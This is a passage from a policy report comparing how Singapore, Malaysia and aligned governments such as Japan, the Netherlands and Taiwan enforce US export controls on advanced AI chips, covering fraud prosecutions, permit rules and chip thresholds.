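Joan Pereira, one of the MPs who questioned Tan in February, asked whether the government would issue guidelines to help companies comply with foreign controls. Tan replied that the government could not cover every control that some country might impose. Less than seven weeks later, on 4 April, his ministry and Singapore Customs issued a two-page circular on advanced chips and AI technology, which was close to what Pereira had asked for.

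Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025) is addressed to traders and declaring agents, the firms that file customs paperwork for others. Its verbs show how much force each part has:

- Companies **must** act transparently and obey "applicable laws and regulations".
- They **should** stay informed about other countries' export controls and take into account what these mean for their business abroad.
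- The government **encourages** them to run a compliance programme, with checks on who their customers and end users are and a watch for warning signs such as odd shipping routes, and to hire lawyers where necessary.

Only the first of these carries a penalty, under laws that already existed. A circular is not legislation, so a trader commits no offence by disregarding it, and Customs cannot use it as grounds to hold a shipment. The threat in the text is likewise limited to "fraudulent or dishonest practices" that companies use to evade controls that apply to them.

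It may still have some indirect legal effect. A trader who received it will find it harder to argue in court that end-user statements seemed a mere formality, and a director who ignored it may find it harder to show the reasonable diligence that Singapore company law requires. Banks and insurers can also ask customers whether they have the checks that the government recommends. The trade journal WorldECR (2025) called the level of warning unprecedented, which seems fair, since the government had stressed six weeks earlier that it had no duty to act.

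The agencies do not name the United States or China in the circular. They refer to "several countries" with unilateral controls and say their position "applies to all our trading partners", which reflects Balakrishnan's point about Beijing and Washington. A warning about American rules alone would look like taking sides, while a general warning lets Singapore tell China that it would treat evasion of Chinese controls the same way. There is some sign that Singapore means this. In February 2026 an MP asked how the government helps companies cope with US technology restrictions and China's rare-earth controls. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on support measures for Singapore-based firms* (2026) cited the same support for both, namely advisories and outreach.

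### How a lie about servers becomes a crime

The prosecutions rest mainly on section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, which covers fraud in connection with contracts for goods or services. A US rule makes a server manufacturer responsible for knowing where its servers will end up, so the manufacturer asks the buyer who will use them. If a buyer in Singapore says it will use the servers itself when it has already arranged to pass them on, and the manufacturer believes this and ships them, the buyer has obtained goods by a dishonest statement. This is an offence in Singapore whatever the goods are.

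Prosecutors therefore have to prove that the statement was false and that the person who made it was dishonest. They don't have to show that the chips were subject to US export controls, that anybody needed an American licence or that the servers reached China. That suits a government that does not want its courts ruling on the validity of American regulations.

K Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs, explained the theory behind the fraud charges to reporters on 3 March 2025 (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He said fraud means making a false statement to induce someone to do what they otherwise would not have done. When a reporter asked who had been deceived, he pointed to Singapore's own agencies, which had received customs documents that might misstate the servers' final destination. The charges instead name the companies that supplied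 the servers as the victims.

To prove a lie about the servers' final destination, prosecutors must find out where the servers went. Shanmugam admitted that Singapore has "no visibility beyond our borders", and it had asked the United States and Malaysia for help. A lie about the end user can be easier to prove. If a company promised to use the servers itself and then sold them to another firm in Singapore, the sales records may be enough, even if nobody finds the servers.

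Fraud law has limits. A company that buys servers intending to keep them, then sells them a year later because it needs cash, did not lie when it bought them. A manufacturer whose staff knew the truth is hard to present as a victim, because the false statement did not induce it to do anything, as Shanmugam's definition requires. Defence lawyers might also argue that the manufacturers were paid in full and lost nothing. Prosecutors could presumably answer that the manufacturers lost control over where their goods went and risked the American penalties they had asked the question to avoid.

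### The Aperia prosecutions

On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. They charged three men the next day. Two were Alan Wei, chief executive of the Singapore company Aperia International, and Aaron Woon, its head of sales. The third was Li Ming, a Chinese national who, police say, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. In March prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025).

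Very little happened in public for the next year. In June 2025 the court adjourned the case until 22 August because police needed time to study new documents and get replies from abroad, Yong reported for Reuters. In April 2026 prosecutors charged a fourth defendant, Aperia International's chief financial officer Jenny Lim, with joining the conspiracy to defraud Dell. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) dates the alleged false statements from November 2023, the month BIS's headquarters test for chip buyers took effect, to February 2025.

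The case grew considerably in July 2026. Police added Super Micro and Asus to the list of suppliers that the Aperia executives had allegedly deceived, brought money laundering charges, and prosecuted companies for the first time: three in the Aperia group, and Luxuriate Your Life. Li had allegedly told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would hold its servers and lease them out, and that he was one of its employees. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) sets out the offences and the maximum sentences for each charge:

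| Offence | Longest prison term | What the accused allegedly did |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud by false representation | 20 years | Misled server suppliers about the end user |
| Acquiring or converting the benefits of crime | 10 years | Took a share of the proceeds, or bought property with it |
| Fraudulent trading | 7 years | Knowingly took part in running a company for a fraudulent purpose |
| Unauthorised computer access | 2 years | Helped someone get into another company's bank account |
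| Lack of diligence as a director | 12 months | Helped a director to neglect his duties |

Companies can only be fined, but the individuals have large sums at stake. Police seized about S$1 million in bank accounts and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (US$43 million), which Wei allegedly bought in part with S$38 million from the fraud. A Singapore court can take the house, while an American fine would be hard to collect from a person in Singapore with no assets in the United States.

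On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies linked to him, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Police say the companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, and Shi faces one charge for each transaction. AsiaOne at one point describes the offence as consenting to fraud, but the maximum sentence it reports, ten years in prison and a S$500,000 fine, is the one for money laundering. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) also describes the charges as laundering.

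These charges extend the law much further than the earlier ones. Prosecutors allege that Aperia International obtained the servers by fraud, which makes the servers the benefits of a crime, and that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe this when his companies took them. They do not accuse him of lying to Dell or anyone else. If the court accepts the prosecutors' theory, any later buyer in Singapore who has reason to suspect that the first buyer got the servers by fraud could be prosecuted. Proof of those 41 sales would also be good evidence from within Singapore that Aperia International was not the end user.

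No verdict had been reported by early December 2026, 21 months after the raids, so the fraud theory has not yet been upheld at trial. Wei pleaded not guilty in July 2026, according to Hess (2026), in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*. The Edge Singapore reported that month that Woon and Lim had not said how they would plead, and Aperia said that its companies and Wei were cooperating fully with the authorities. The first four defendants were due at a pre-trial conference on 3 July, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026), and Wei was due in court again on 6 July to face his additional charges.

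### Checks and "trusted access"

Singapore did not retaliate or change its law when BIS announced the new licence requirement on 16 November 2026. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that the digital and trade ministries said the next morning that they were talking to affected companies and to US officials about the rule's scope. At a conference in San Francisco, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, repeated that Singapore does not condone companies using it to break other countries' laws. But she promised action only against those who "violate Singapore's laws", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

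The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most concrete offer. On 17 November, after a regional summit in Manila, he said that Singapore could facilitate American checks on how companies in the country use advanced chips, according to Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. It had done so in June 2025, when BIS officers visited the cloud company Megaspeed. Wong also said that the new rule would reduce the volume of chips sold through Singapore but delivered elsewhere, and that the country could manage this. He was more concerned about the much smaller number used by data centres in Singapore.

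This offer is clever because BIS needs Singapore's consent for such checks, and Singapore can easily give it without passing a new law or having its officers apply American rules. But it suits the problem badly, because American inspectors can count servers in a Singapore data centre, but most of the servers that Singapore companies buy are in other countries. The useful evidence in Singapore about those servers is invoices and emails, and inspectors who cannot compel disclosure will see only what the company hands over.

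Also on 17 November, Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The two governments agreed to follow up on "practical arrangements" for continued "trusted access" to American technology. "Trusted access" also appears in the headline of Ng (2026), *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. Neither government has publicly defined the term. The obvious bargain would be quicker licences for companies that Singapore has vetted and that agree to inspections, but the two governments have not announced such a deal.

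Washington's tone has since warmed. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told reporters that he wanted Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres, and praised its cooperation with the new rules. He left questions about continuing investigations to the Commerce and Justice departments (Garekar 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*). Commerce, which also issues the licences, is the agency that matters most to Singapore's data centres, and Helberg's praise does not commit it. Singapore was still on the list of five countries when he spoke.

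Helberg added that Washington wants to know who can use a chip from abroad, as well as where it is installed. Singapore's existing approach does little to address remote use, because a data centre that openly rents its chips to a Chinese company deceives nobody and breaks no Singapore rule that ministers have mentioned.

### The honest exporter

Critics in Washington can fairly object that Singapore punishes false statements about an export rather than the export itself. Suppose a trader there buys 50 servers with H200 chips from a failed data centre, promises the seller nothing about their future use, fills in every customs form truthfully and ships them to Shenzhen. Without a US licence, this breaks US law, but it is not fraud under Singapore law. The trader may need a Singapore permit, since eight H200s have the same APP as eight H100s, but could apply for it honestly and might well get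 it. For the US, the result is the same as if the trader had lied, because the Chinese buyer still gets 400 chips.

In practice, few exporters can be this honest. New AI servers come from fairly few manufacturers, which ask about end users because their own supply of chips depends on it. Someone who wants new servers for China has to lie to them or find a salesman willing to ignore where the servers are going. The gap is more serious for second-hand servers and small resellers, and it should widen as companies replace and sell the H100s they bought in 2023 and 2024.

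Singapore could close the gap by writing its own control on AI chips, as Malaysia has done with its permit. When a reporter asked in March 2025 whether the government would tighten the law, Shanmugam said that existing laws were adequate and the problem was enforcement, though he did not rule out changes if new facts emerged. The case against changing the law is diplomatic, because a rule against sending AI chips to China would be hard to present to Beijing as neutral and would weaken the argument that Singapore follows only controls that many countries have agreed on.

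### American law under another name

The opposite objection is that Singapore already enforces US export controls and merely calls the offence fraud. A fair amount of evidence supports this. Manufacturers ask about end users largely because American law makes them, and otherwise nobody in Singapore would care whether a server stayed with its first buyer. According to techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, the charge sheets of March 2025 refer to an "authorised ultimate consignee", and "ultimate consignee" is a term from the US regulations. The raids came eight days after the parliamentary debate, while American lawmakers were demanding action. Shanmugam said the case was unrelated to speculation about US controls and began with an anonymous tip-off, without a request from any government. But he also said Singapore had offered to support any US investigation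 if the servers contained controlled items.

Singapore's fraud law also covers more conduct whenever the American rules expand. Because of the November 2026 control on data centres, suppliers will probably start asking buyers to promise not to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A Singapore operator that makes this promise while planning to break it would risk up to 20 years in prison, although Singapore's parliament has never voted to restrict such rentals.

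Still, the two systems treat defendants differently. BIS can fine a company that did not know it was breaking the rules, and can put a foreign company on the Entity List without a trial. A Singapore prosecutor has to prove dishonesty beyond reasonable doubt. The police sometimes decide that this cannot be proved, as they did in February 2026 over the customs declarations in the Megaspeed case. Singapore also punishes lies that would not matter under US export law. A buyer who lied to Dell about the end user could still have committed fraud even if Washington had been willing to license the sale to China.

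The charge is about half right. Singapore's courts protect the promises that companies make to their suppliers, and at present the most valuable of those promises exist because of American law. Whether this is neutral depends on how Singapore would handle the reverse case. If a trader in Singapore told a Chinese supplier that a shipment of rare-earth magnets was for a local factory, and then sent it to an American missile manufacturer, that would be the same offence under section 424B, with the same maximum sentence. Singapore has announced no such prosecution. If Beijing ever provides evidence of such an offence, ministers will have to decide whether to act on what they said about all trading partners.

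## Malaysia: a domestic permit for chips leaving the country

Unlike Singapore, which chose not to write its own control on AI chips, Malaysia announced one on 14 July 2025. Its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) said that advanced AI chips would need a Malaysian permit to leave the country or pass through it. An exporter who ignores this requirement can be imprisoned even if they have not lied to anyone.

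### The case for a Malaysian rule

Before July 2025, Malaysian customs officers might have had no legal ground to hold AI servers bound for Shenzhen if the paperwork was accurate. MITI announced the permit requirement in a press statement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), which gives its purpose as closing "regulatory gaps" while the ministry considers a more permanent listing. Making unpermitted export a local offence also makes it easier for Malaysia to help the United States later, for example with an extradition request.

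A domestic rule also keeps Malaysia in charge of enforcement. Its officials assess the shipment, its prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and its courts hear the case. This matters to a government that wants to buy chips from both the United States and China. In November 2025 Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, then trade minister, told parliament that Malaysia wanted access to chips from both countries, such as Nvidia's and Huawei's Ascend. He presented the permit as part of this policy, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Practises Neutral, Inclusive Approach To AI Chip Access*.

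Malaysia also has money at stake. Approved data-centre investment grew from RM1.25 billion in 2021 to RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 alone (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). By the end of September the year's total was RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion), more than a third of all the investment Malaysia had approved (Mustaffa 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). Most of these data centres are worth little without chips whose supply Washington can cut off. MITI therefore told companies in its press statement to respect the international obligations that apply to them so that they avoid "secondary sanctions", which are penalties on outsiders for dealing with a sanctioned party.

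Malaysia introduced the controls after pressure from Washington, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). But the investment argument doesn't depend on whose idea the rule was. If the alternative was an American licence requirement for the whole country, a modest permit system was a small burden to accept to try to prevent it.

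### From form to permit

The legal basis is section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all control. It applies to goods that are not on Malaysia's Strategic Items List but that the exporter knows or suspects will be used in a "restricted activity". MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) applies the section to AI chips, and MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* turns it into a procedure:

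1. The exporter compares the product with the directive's technical annex.
2. If the product meets the specification, or the exporter cannot tell, the exporter fills in an AI Chips Assessment form and emails it to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before shipment.
3. The secretariat replies by email, telling the exporter whether the shipment needs a permit.
4. If it does, the exporter applies for one, attaching a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin and the manufacturer's export control classification.

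The form requires the exporter to give the model and quantity of the chips, the end user's name and address, the final destination, the carrier and the tracking number. It also has boxes for whether the end user is a military body and whether anyone has sanctioned or flagged it. The guideline applies the procedure inside free zones too. Its warning signs include shell companies, new firms placing large orders, and orders for more chips than a data centre plausibly needs. A company with an approved compliance programme may get one permit for several shipments.

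The maximum penalties depend on intent:

| | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional, or with knowledge | 10 years in prison, a fine of RM10 million, or both | A fine of RM20 million |
| Unintentional, or without knowledge | 5 years in prison, a fine of RM5 million, or both | A fine of RM10 million |

These fines are small for a company. RM20 million is about US$5 million, or little more than 1% of the US$390 million in transactions that prosecutors described in Singapore's Aperia case. The prison terms are a better deterrent, and they apply to people who could not be convicted under Singapore's fraud law, because a Malaysian prosecutor does not have to prove dishonesty.

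Malaysia's permit rule restricts chip exports mainly by requiring traders to attach an American re-export licence. This requirement would cover honest traders, whom Singapore's fraud law does not reach. If the secretariat requires a permit to send H200 servers to Shenzhen, the trader must produce a licence that BIS would probably have refused.

This weakens the claim that the rule keeps the decision in Malaysian hands. Malaysia can block a shipment that Washington has licensed, but it can't easily approve one that Washington has refused, because the applicant has no US licence to attach. The form's checklist asks for the licence "if applicable", presumably to cover destinations where BIS doesn't require one. Malaysia controls the investigation and the trial, but BIS largely controls the policy for chips going to China.

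### The technical annex

Malaysia also took its technical thresholds from the United States. The main entry, which Malaysia numbers 3U090, mirrors the American entry 3A090, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. It uses total processing performance (TPP), the same measure that BIS uses, and a second figure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area counts only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors. A chip is covered if it meets any of these tests:

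- a TPP of at least 4,800;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92;
- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The density threshold is meant to stop manufacturers from selling several small, efficient chips in place of one big one. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if they were not designed or marketed for data centres.

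| Nvidia chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 608.5 | 8.7 | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No |

The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for video games. Other entries in the annex extend the control to computers that contain a covered chip. Read literally, the guideline means that a student taking a gaming computer with this card home to Beijing should email the ministry a month before the flight.

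The H20 presents the opposite problem, because Malaysia's annex does not cover it even though BIS was already controlling it. Nvidia designed the chip for China, just under the American thresholds, and it scores 32 points below Malaysia's threshold of 2,400. In April 2025 Washington told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China anyway. Malaysia copied the published thresholds three months later without adding the H20.

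Still, the annex is a better test for AI chips than Singapore's older measure of computer speed, and Malaysia was willing to adopt a unilateral American standard to get it.

### Four official descriptions of one rule

MITI and its minister have described the rule's scope in four different ways:

| Official text | Chips | What the exporter must do |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement, July 2025 | High-performance chips of US origin | Get a permit |
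| Directive, July 2025 | Any chip that meets the annex | Notify MITI if the exporter knows or suspects a restricted activity |
| Industry guideline | Any chip that meets the annex, or might | File the form every time, and get a permit if MITI requires one |
| Minister's reply, November 2025 | AI chips | Get a permit |

The difference over origin is easier to resolve. The law firm Rahmat Lim, in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), points out that the directive applies regardless of where a chip comes from, and Baker McKenzie agrees. This broader reading should prevail because the directive is the legal instrument and the press statement only explains it.

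Malaysia's law covers more than chips "of US origin", which helps prosecutors. Customs rules would normally treat an Nvidia chip that TSMC makes and packages in Taiwan as Taiwanese, so if the law were limited to US-origin chips, a smuggler's lawyer could argue that it missed most of the chips Washington cares about.

The broader reading also covers Chinese chips. Outside estimates of the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C give it a TPP of about 12,500, well over the threshold. This helps Malaysia tell Beijing that the rule is neutral. How an exporter of Huawei servers would comply is less clear, because the exporter would need a re-export licence from China, and China may have no such licence to issue. The same difficulty arises with Nvidia's chips, whose formal country of origin is Taiwan, but the assessment form avoids this problem by naming the US licence.

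The condition about suspicion is a much bigger problem. Under the directive, a restricted activity means supporting weapons of mass destruction or the systems that deliver them, or dealing with people who do so. Rahmat Lim concludes that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect such a use does not have to notify anyone. For the same reason, Baker McKenzie questions how far the rule covers ordinary sales to Chinese technology companies. If the firms are right, a trader could send H100s to a games studio in Shenzhen without filing a form.

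The ministry has two possible answers. The first relies on the part of the definition that covers dealing with people engaged in weapons work. China has nuclear weapons, and the definition makes no exception for the recognised nuclear powers, so a university or cloud company that serves a missile institute could be covered. This might include some large Chinese buyers, but not the games studio.

The other answer is that the ministry's own warning gives every exporter grounds for suspicion. MITI seems to have relied on this idea a month later in *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 2/2025* (2025), which covers isocyanates, a family of industrial chemicals that can also go into missiles. In it, the controller said that the chemicals may be used in a restricted activity and that "with this information" anyone exporting them must apply for a permit. But the comparison also helps the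 defence, because MITI evidently knew how to demand a permit outright, yet kept the condition about suspicion in the chip directive.

A court would start from section 12, and a ministry guideline cannot normally create an offence that the Act does not contain. The lawyers' reading therefore looks stronger in a criminal trial. In everyday business, freight companies will probably follow the guideline anyway, because they have little to gain from challenging it and their directors could go to prison if they lost.

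### Imports, tenants and remote users

The permit applies only when chips leave or pass through Malaysia. The country requires no licence to import them, and its data centres do not have to disclose their end users, as Teoh reports. The Act was not designed to regulate either. The long title of Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) covers export, transhipment, transit and brokering, but not imports.

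The rule therefore does not cover transfers inside Malaysia or remote use from China. It also seems not to cover a sale that a trader in Kuala Lumpur invoices if the servers ship directly from Taiwan to Thailand, because the Act regulates brokers of listed goods but the chip directive does not mention brokering.

Remote use is probably the largest of these. Teoh cites an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Restricting remote use would hurt the investment the permit was meant to protect, which may be why the government didn't restrict it.

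The lack of import records also makes the export control harder to enforce. If the ministry doesn't know that 1,000 servers arrived, it won't notice that only 900 remain. The ministry depends on exporters to report their own shipments, which smugglers are the least likely to do.

### No listing, and no reported prosecution

MITI said in July 2025 that it was reviewing whether to put the chips on the Strategic Items List. Listing would settle the dispute over suspicion, because a listed item needs a permit whatever the exporter knows about its use. The chips do not appear to have been listed. In April 2026 the ministry's page *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* showed a list last amended on 2 June 2025, six weeks before the directive. In July 2026 Malaysia notified the measure to the World Trade Organization as a control on "unlisted strategic goods", according to the WTO's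 *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). Some AI servers may already need a permit because they fall under older categories on the list for fast computers or encryption.

Malaysia also used its WTO notice to justify the permit. WTO rules generally forbid export restrictions, so a member that imposes one has to name an exception. Malaysia cited the exceptions for security and for protecting life and health, along with Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. Citing the resolution lets Malaysia present the permit as a duty to the United Nations. The resolution does require effective export controls, but it does not mention AI chips, and Malaysia's thresholds come from the United States.

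A slow legislative process may partly explain the delay. In January 2025, MITI consulted on 33 amendments to the Act and its regulations, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia*. One would let MITI update the list by notification instead of an order in the official gazette. Another would give officers stronger powers to examine documents and digital data. MITI hoped the changes would take effect by 1 January 2026, but its April 2026 page lists no amending Act.

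Malaysia has apparently not published how many permits exporters have sought or officials have refused, and no prosecution under the directive had become public by early December 2026. Police have been investigating alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025, but that inquiry began before the directive existed. It is therefore hard to tell whether few controlled chips leave Malaysia or whether those who move them don't file forms. The ministry could help clarify this by publishing the number of forms filed, which would at least show how many exporters are trying to comply.

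### The response to the November 2026 rule

Malaysia's government was already discussing a stronger system by the time BIS put the country on its list of five. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres. Applicants would have to disclose who operates a facility, where it is and how many AI processors it will bring in. These disclosures would fill much of the gap in import records, but they would not reveal who uses the chips remotely from abroad unless the final version also covers tenants and their customers. A day later MITI said it was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had since left the country and, if so, whether lawfully.

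The government did not protest much against the American rule itself. Johari said on 18 November that data centres should comply with it, and that it would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The minister's statement was firmer than Singapore's position that companies should take foreign controls into account, but it created no new offence.

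Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia also asked the US embassy and American trade representatives what the rule meant for licensing and for data-centre services to third parties. The ministry promised to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially explained the requirements. The rule took effect the next day, before operators had that explanation.

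The government insisted on handling suspected re-exports through its own procedure. Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence that data-centre tenants had broken US rules by trading or re-exporting chips, and that "we cannot simply accuse". The deputy minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament on 19 November that Malaysian authorities would review the shipments under domestic law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The permit rule applies only to shipments since 14 July 2025, so for earlier ones the authorities would need to show a false declaration or some other offence.

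On 1 December, Johari told parliament that Malaysia could hardly enforce the American rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and that he had asked Washington for a list of importers. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), the names would let officials follow shipments in a public registry.

The complaint is fair about chips already in the country. Customs codes generally do not distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones, and the sellers know their customers much better than the Malaysian government does. BIS may not have a complete list either, because most Malaysian buyers needed no licence before November. The complaint is weaker for future shipments, because Malaysia licenses imports of many other goods and could do the same for AI chips even if Washington shares no information.

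### Seven companies on a foreign list

MITI's action on 24 November is the hardest to reconcile with Malaysia's insistence on domestic law. BIS had just added the cloud company Megaspeed and six related firms to its Entity List over suspected chip diversion. MITI responded the same day by having the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (Mida), the agency that promotes and approves investment, contact every data-centre operator. Mida was to advise them not to host the seven firms, lease them space or provide them with services, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*.

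Newspapers disagreed about how binding the message was. Tan writes that Malaysia would "urge" and "advise" operators, while Malaysiakini's headline was *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026). Tan's wording fits the law better, since MITI cited no statute that would make it an offence to ignore the message.

Mida advised operators to provide no services at all to listed companies, which goes further than the US listing itself requires. The Entity List is not a general ban on doing business with a company, so an operator that supplies a listed tenant with only floor space and electricity does not necessarily break US law. It may break the law if it knows that the tenant's servers are there because of a violation, since US rules also forbid storing or servicing such goods.

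A fair criticism is that this gives a foreign government's list effect in Malaysia without legislation. BIS listed the firms without a trial, and no Malaysian court or agency had found that they broke the law. The government now wanted the whole industry to shut out Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Less than two weeks earlier, Johari had said that if Speedmatrix bought chips for its own use, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it.

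MITI also had reason to be careful with the list. BIS had placed three of the seven firms under Malaysia, but MITI said that one of them, the Indonesian company PT Megaspeed International, was not a Malaysian entity and had no data-centre business in Malaysia. The ministry made this correction in the same statement that asked operators to act on the list.

The government can reply that an advisory doesn't force anyone to act. Operators already had a strong commercial reason to drop these tenants, because their own supply of chips depends on the US government's goodwill. The advisory saved smaller companies from having to find and interpret a US notice themselves. It was also faster than a new law, which would have taken months, during which a listed firm could have moved its servers.

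That defence is formally correct, but it understates the pressure on companies. A company that wants Mida's approval for its next building will not treat the agency's advice as optional. Because the advice is not law, it also gives operators little protection. An operator that is sued for evicting a tenant mid-lease cannot argue that a statute required the eviction, and the tenant has no Malaysian decision to appeal.

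Malaysian law already has a more formal way to exclude a company. MITI lists an order under the Strategic Trade Act that names restricted and prohibited end users, and separate regulations for removing prohibited ones. Malaysia might not have been able to add Megaspeed to that order, because the Act is about weapons of mass destruction and the American allegation concerns chips. But parliament could create a similar list for AI chips, with published reasons and a right of review. The criticism of the method therefore seems sound, even if all seven firms turn out to deserve exclusion.

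An advisory does have one political advantage over such a law. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that his government would not accept conditions that stop China or other countries from investing and producing chips in Malaysia. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved about RM60 billion of investment from American companies and about RM38 billion from Chinese companies. An advisory lets the government address Washington's concerns about seven firms without asking parliament to vote on a general rule that Beijing would see as aimed at China, and the government can withdraw the advice as quickly as it gave it.

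## Governments that align their controls with Washington's

Malaysia can quickly withdraw its advice about Megaspeed. Other governments have made commitments to American policy that look firmer, though these vary widely in strength. Some have written matching controls into their own law, some have accepted security conditions in return for chips, and many have signed trade or economic agreements with a clause on export controls. A Dutch company commits an offence if it ships a lithography machine to China without the required licence, whereas the Pax Silica declaration is not legally binding on governments.

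### The case for alignment

Governments have the best reason to align their controls with Washington's when they share the fear behind the American rules. Chinese forces regularly rehearse a blockade of Taiwan, and if AI chips make those forces better, Taiwan would suffer before the United States does. Japan is in a similar position. Such governments would bear the harm themselves, so they have their own reason to stop the sale of AI chips to China.

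A second argument for alignment is access to chips. Data centres need new chips every few years, and a government whose officials already check buyers and end uses can ask BIS for quick licences, or for no licence requirement at all. The Dutch government made a similar argument about its industry when it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group for securing the AI supply chain. It said in *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) that membership would help the country keep its leading role in the chip sector.

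Alignment can also give a government some say over rules that would apply to its companies anyway. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over exports of two older chipmaking machine models to certain Chinese factories. The machines are made by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market. In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for those models, and ASML began applying to the Dutch government instead of the US government. The change probably had little effect on China's access to the machines, but a Dutch minister now answers to parliament for each licensing decision.

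The main argument against alignment is that US policy keeps changing. To match that policy, a country might have banned all exports of H200 chips to China in 2025. BIS then relaxed its policy in January 2026, but only for exports from the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. American exporters could therefore apply to make sales that the aligned country's traders would have given up.

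### Matching laws in Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan

Japan and the Netherlands agreed with the United States in January 2023 to restrict chipmaking equipment. None of the three published the agreement, and each government then acted under its own law.

On 23 July 2023, Japan began controlling exports of 23 more types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for cleaning, depositing and etching the layers of a chip and for printing the pattern. Exporters need a licence for each shipment except to 42 friendly countries and territories, where the procedure is simpler. China is not one of the 42, so the stricter requirement applies to it even though the rule does not name it.

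The Dutch regulation took effect on 1 September 2023. It covers ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and a film of water to print fine circuits. ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, were already under multilateral control, and the Dutch government had not allowed any to go to China. The Netherlands based the new rule on an article of the EU's export control regulation that lets a member state control unlisted goods for public security reasons. It extended the rule in 2024 and again in 2025, when it added some measuring and inspection equipment.

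Both laws require exporters to apply for permission, which officials can refuse. Courts can punish anyone who ships without it, regardless of what the exporter told the buyer or the manufacturer. Prosecutors do not have to prove fraud, as they do in Singapore, or that the exporter suspected a weapons use, as they might have to in Malaysia.

Taiwan's most visible step came in June 2025, when its trade authority added 601 foreign people and companies to its list of restricted buyers, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Taiwanese companies need a permit to send them controlled goods. American law already covered much of this trade, but Taiwan had a recent reason to want its own controls. In late 2024, researchers found a TSMC-made part in a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had apparently made the part for another customer, and Reuters later reported that TSMC might face an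 American penalty of more than US$1 billion.

Taiwan's list, like the Entity List, cannot keep up with new shell companies. Taiwan also controls goods by technical description, but it copies the EU's list. For ordinary computers, that list uses the same 64-bit speed test that leaves some of the newest AI servers uncontrolled in Singapore. If a trader in Taipei sends such servers to an unlisted company in Shenzhen, prosecutors may have to build their case on false paperwork, much as prosecutors in Singapore do.

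Taiwan has been tougher about protecting know-how. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees under the National Security Act over secrets from the company's most advanced production process, and later charged the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker. These cases reveal little about how Taiwan polices finished chips, but they show that it enforces its national security law, even against a company from an aligned country.

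### Why Washington asked equipment makers' states for more

The United States wanted full licensing systems from the Netherlands and Japan but long accepted much less from Singapore, mostly because the three countries differ in what they can supply.

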